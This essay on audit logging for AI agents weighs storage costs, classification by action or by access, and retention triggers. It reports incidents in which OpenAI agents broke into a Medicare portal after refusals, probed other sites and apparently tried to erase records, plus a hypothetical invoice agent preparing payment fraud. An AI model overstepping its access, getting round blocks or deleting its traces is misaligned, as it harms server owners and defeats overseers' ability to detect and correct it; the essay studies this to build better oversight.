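- Storage costs $0.02 per gigabyte per month, an assumed price.

If the recorder saves the full input of every call, one run takes up

50 × 40 + 8 × (0 + 1 + … + 49) = 11,800 KB, or 11.8 MB.

If the log saves each new piece once and records the order in which the harness sent the pieces, the run needs only 40 + 50 × 8 = 440 KB. An investigator can rebuild every input from either version of the log.

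| | Every input saved in full | Each piece saved once |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 11.8 MB | 0.44 MB |
| One day | 11.8 GB | 0.44 GB |
| Seven years | 30 TB | 1.1 TB |
| Seven years' storage for one run | 2 cents | Less than 0.1 cents |
| Yearly bill once seven years of logs have built up | About $7,200 | About $270 |

Keeping three copies would triple these amounts, but even the wasteful method would then cost only about 6 cents a run. If an agent works from screenshots, storing fifty 1 MB images for seven years would add about 8 cents a run.

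Storage costs are much higher for an AI company. OpenAI is searching roughly 50 petabytes of data for unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity*. Storing that much would cost $1 million a month at the assumed price. Records are useful only if someone can search them in time, and OpenAI expects its review to take months. It has already told more than 100 organisations about incidents that involved them.

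### When a web read becomes a break-in

One of those incidents shows a serious weakness in sorting logs by action. On 18 June 2026, US time, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicines as part of an internal test of its abilities, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026). By the table above, such a task needs only an audit trail.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes what happened next, using emails and text messages that a minister tabled in the Australian parliament. The agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and found a way to run instructions on the server through the public reporting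 page without a password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file and read it back.

Every step, including those that took control of someone else's server, used the same channel as an ordinary web read. A logger that classified tool calls by name would therefore probably have labelled them all "web request", the lowest level in the table.

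The failed attempts would have been an important warning, but a log of only successful reads would omit them and make the agent's behaviour at the institute look innocent. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said that the agent's contact with the institute and two state bodies appeared "entirely normal", with only public information accessed (Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*). His statement is compatible with the later account, because failed attempts obtain no information.

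The case also shows how long discovery can take.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent enters the portal |
| 11 August | OpenAI discovers the breach during a review of past runs, according to TechRadar |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a mailbox that Services Australia, the agency in charge of Medicare, uses for tips from the public |
| 11 September | The agency's security team sees the email |
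| 15 September | The team confirms the vulnerability |
| 24 September | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announces the breach |

Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the Australian government did not detect the breach itself and that Albanese said an investigation would look into why. OpenAI found the breach only because it still had records of a run that nobody had flagged as suspicious. If OpenAI had deleted ordinary transcripts after 30 days, its evidence would have disappeared in July. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that OpenAI is now reviewing its agents' tests as far back as November 2025.

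OpenAI told the agency that it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records, personal information or credentials, deleted anything or left itself a way back in, and offered to provide supporting evidence. Forensic logs are most useful for claims like this, because "no evidence of access" is reassuring only if the log would have recorded any access. Without a second account of what happened, the agency has to compare OpenAI's transcript with whatever its own ageing server recorded. The harm was small by most accounts, so the main argument for better records here is that they could have established that sooner and more convincingly.

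Similar incidents occurred beyond the Medicare portal. *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites* (Smalley, 2026) reports an investigation by Asymmetric Security, a digital forensics startup, into OpenAI agents' activity on 55 organisations' websites between March and September. Most of the data the agents collected was public, but the investigators also found that agents had tried to locate exposed settings files, create accounts and route requests through other companies' services. They also found signs that agents had tried to erase records.

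### Harm from harmless steps

Even correct labels would miss some harm that comes from several actions combined. For example, an invoice agent might prepare a fraud by looking up which suppliers expect a large payment next week, reading a few old emails from one of them, and telling the customer's accounts department that the supplier has changed banks. Reading the list and the emails is routine, and the table lists only a tamper-evident trail for messages.

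OpenAI's *Our commitment to zero data retention* makes a similar point about misuse. It says that harmful intentions often become clear only when someone views several interactions together, and that risks can develop during an agent's task, such as when the agent keeps acting after a user tells it to stop.

Classification by action therefore fails in at least three ways. It can mislabel a step, as with the Medicare requests. It can miss a harmful combination of correctly labelled steps. It may also trigger full logging too late. The email that prompted the change of payee arrived before the agent requested the change, so a full log starting at 10:41 would include the new account number but omit the email.

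General-purpose tools make labels even less useful. A coding agent often has a single tool that runs any command, so listing a folder and deleting a database are the same kind of tool call with different text.

### Classifying by access

An alternative is to set the logging level for a whole run before it starts, based on the most damaging thing the agent could do with its access. If the invoice agent can change a payee, the manufacturer keeps a full forensic log of every run, even those in which the agent only reads emails. The log then contains everything that led up to a damaging action, and nobody has to recognise a dangerous step as it happens.

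This method records many uneventful runs in detail. A company can reduce the number by splitting the work between two agents. For example, one could answer suppliers' questions without being able to edit their details, while the other handles the few requests for changes. The split also makes harm less likely because it narrows access.

The method also depends on operators knowing what the agent can reach, and they may get this wrong. OpenAI had not meant the agents that attacked Hugging Face to have internet access. The Medicare agent was supposed to do research, but it could send requests it composed itself to live servers anywhere. An operator should classify such an agent by that ability rather than by its task. An agent that can read only saved copies of web pages is better suited to an ordinary audit trail, because it never contacts the websites.

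### Recording everything briefly

The third approach is to record every run in full, delete the content after a fixed period, and keep it longer if a trigger occurs. Albanese said the portal had repeatedly refused the Medicare agent before the agent found a way around the blocks. Software could treat that pattern as a trigger and keep the record longer whenever a site refuses an agent and the agent then succeeds there by a different route.

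Triggers for keeping records can be much more sensitive than alarms. False alarms wake people up, and after enough of them people stop paying attention, whereas keeping a record unnecessarily costs a fraction of a cent in storage and sacrifices some privacy. The manufacturer can therefore keep every run that includes a refusal, even if nearly all of those runs are harmless.

Monitoring designed to raise alarms can also trigger forensic logging. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a layered system at OpenAI. Probes look for patterns in the model's internal activity, other models then examine its reasoning and tool use, and investigative agents can read the full transcript. When a model in training exploited a network fault to reach the internet in September 2026, the system flagged it within 15 minutes, and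 a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

The chance that a full record survives depends on both the triggers and the retention period. Let t be the share of harmful runs that set off a trigger in time, and f the share of the remaining harmful runs that someone discovers before the content expires. The share of harmful runs with a surviving record is

t + (1 − t) × f.

Suppose triggers catch 70% of harmful runs, and people discover 40% of the rest within a 30-day retention period. The full record then survives in 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.4, or 82%, of cases. If extending the period to 180 days raises the share people discover in time from 40% to 90%, the record survives in 97% of cases. If the period stays at 30 days but triggers catch 90% of harmful runs, it survives in 94%.

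Deleting the other records saves little money, but it improves privacy because the company holds far fewer transcripts. The company in the storage estimate would hold about 2.6 million full transcripts if it kept everything for seven years, but only about 80,000 if it kept everything for 30 days and 2% of runs for the full seven years.

An operator that controls the triggers for forensic logging can let inconvenient records expire, so the deletion log should include the rule that allowed each deletion. The triggers should run where the agent can't change them.

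### Strict logging everywhere, or tiers?

The case for keeping a full forensic log of every run is stronger than the cost test suggests. Nobody knows in advance which runs will matter. The Medicare breach, for example, began with a question about public spending. Applying one standard to every run also means that an agent can't end up in a less closely logged tier by accident, and a dishonest operator can't put an embarrassing task there. Text is cheap to store, and the recorder and the witness cost less per run as the number of runs grows.

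Privacy is the main objection to logging everything, because the GDPR would hardly allow a company to keep every employee's conversations for seven years just in case. Confidentiality can matter just as much to a business. OpenAI notes that some recent model deployments required customers to let their AI provider keep sensitive content for safety monitoring, which conflicts with many organisations' security obligations or commitments to others.

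Strict logging everywhere could also lower the quality of the most important logs. An independent recorder needs maintenance whenever a harness changes its format, and someone has to check the hashes and investigate mismatches. A small security team can probably do this well for four agents, but not for four hundred. The extra records also slow searches.

Tiers fit Nian and colleagues' definition of auditability, which lets each deployment set its own thresholds for coverage, detail and integrity. But tiers based only on actions have the gaps described above, and an operator may try to save money by putting its own agents in a lower tier than they warrant.

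It is probably best to apply the lightweight protections to every agent and reserve the resource-intensive ones for agents with dangerous access. A hash chain, an outside witness and a record of refused requests use few resources and reveal little, so even an agent that summarises public documents can have them. The operator then decides, based on the agent's access, whether to add an independent recorder and how long to keep full inputs. Triggers extend that period for particular runs.

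The manufacturer could keep the full content of the invoice agent's runs for seven years if they changed a payee and for six months otherwise. It might keep the full content of its meeting-notes agent's runs for only a week, because that agent can't send anything outside the company. The manufacturer could publish these choices in an "Auditability Card", which Nian and colleagues propose as a short public description of how well others can audit an agent system. A supplier that wanted records kept for longer than six months could then ask for this before anyone changed its bank details.
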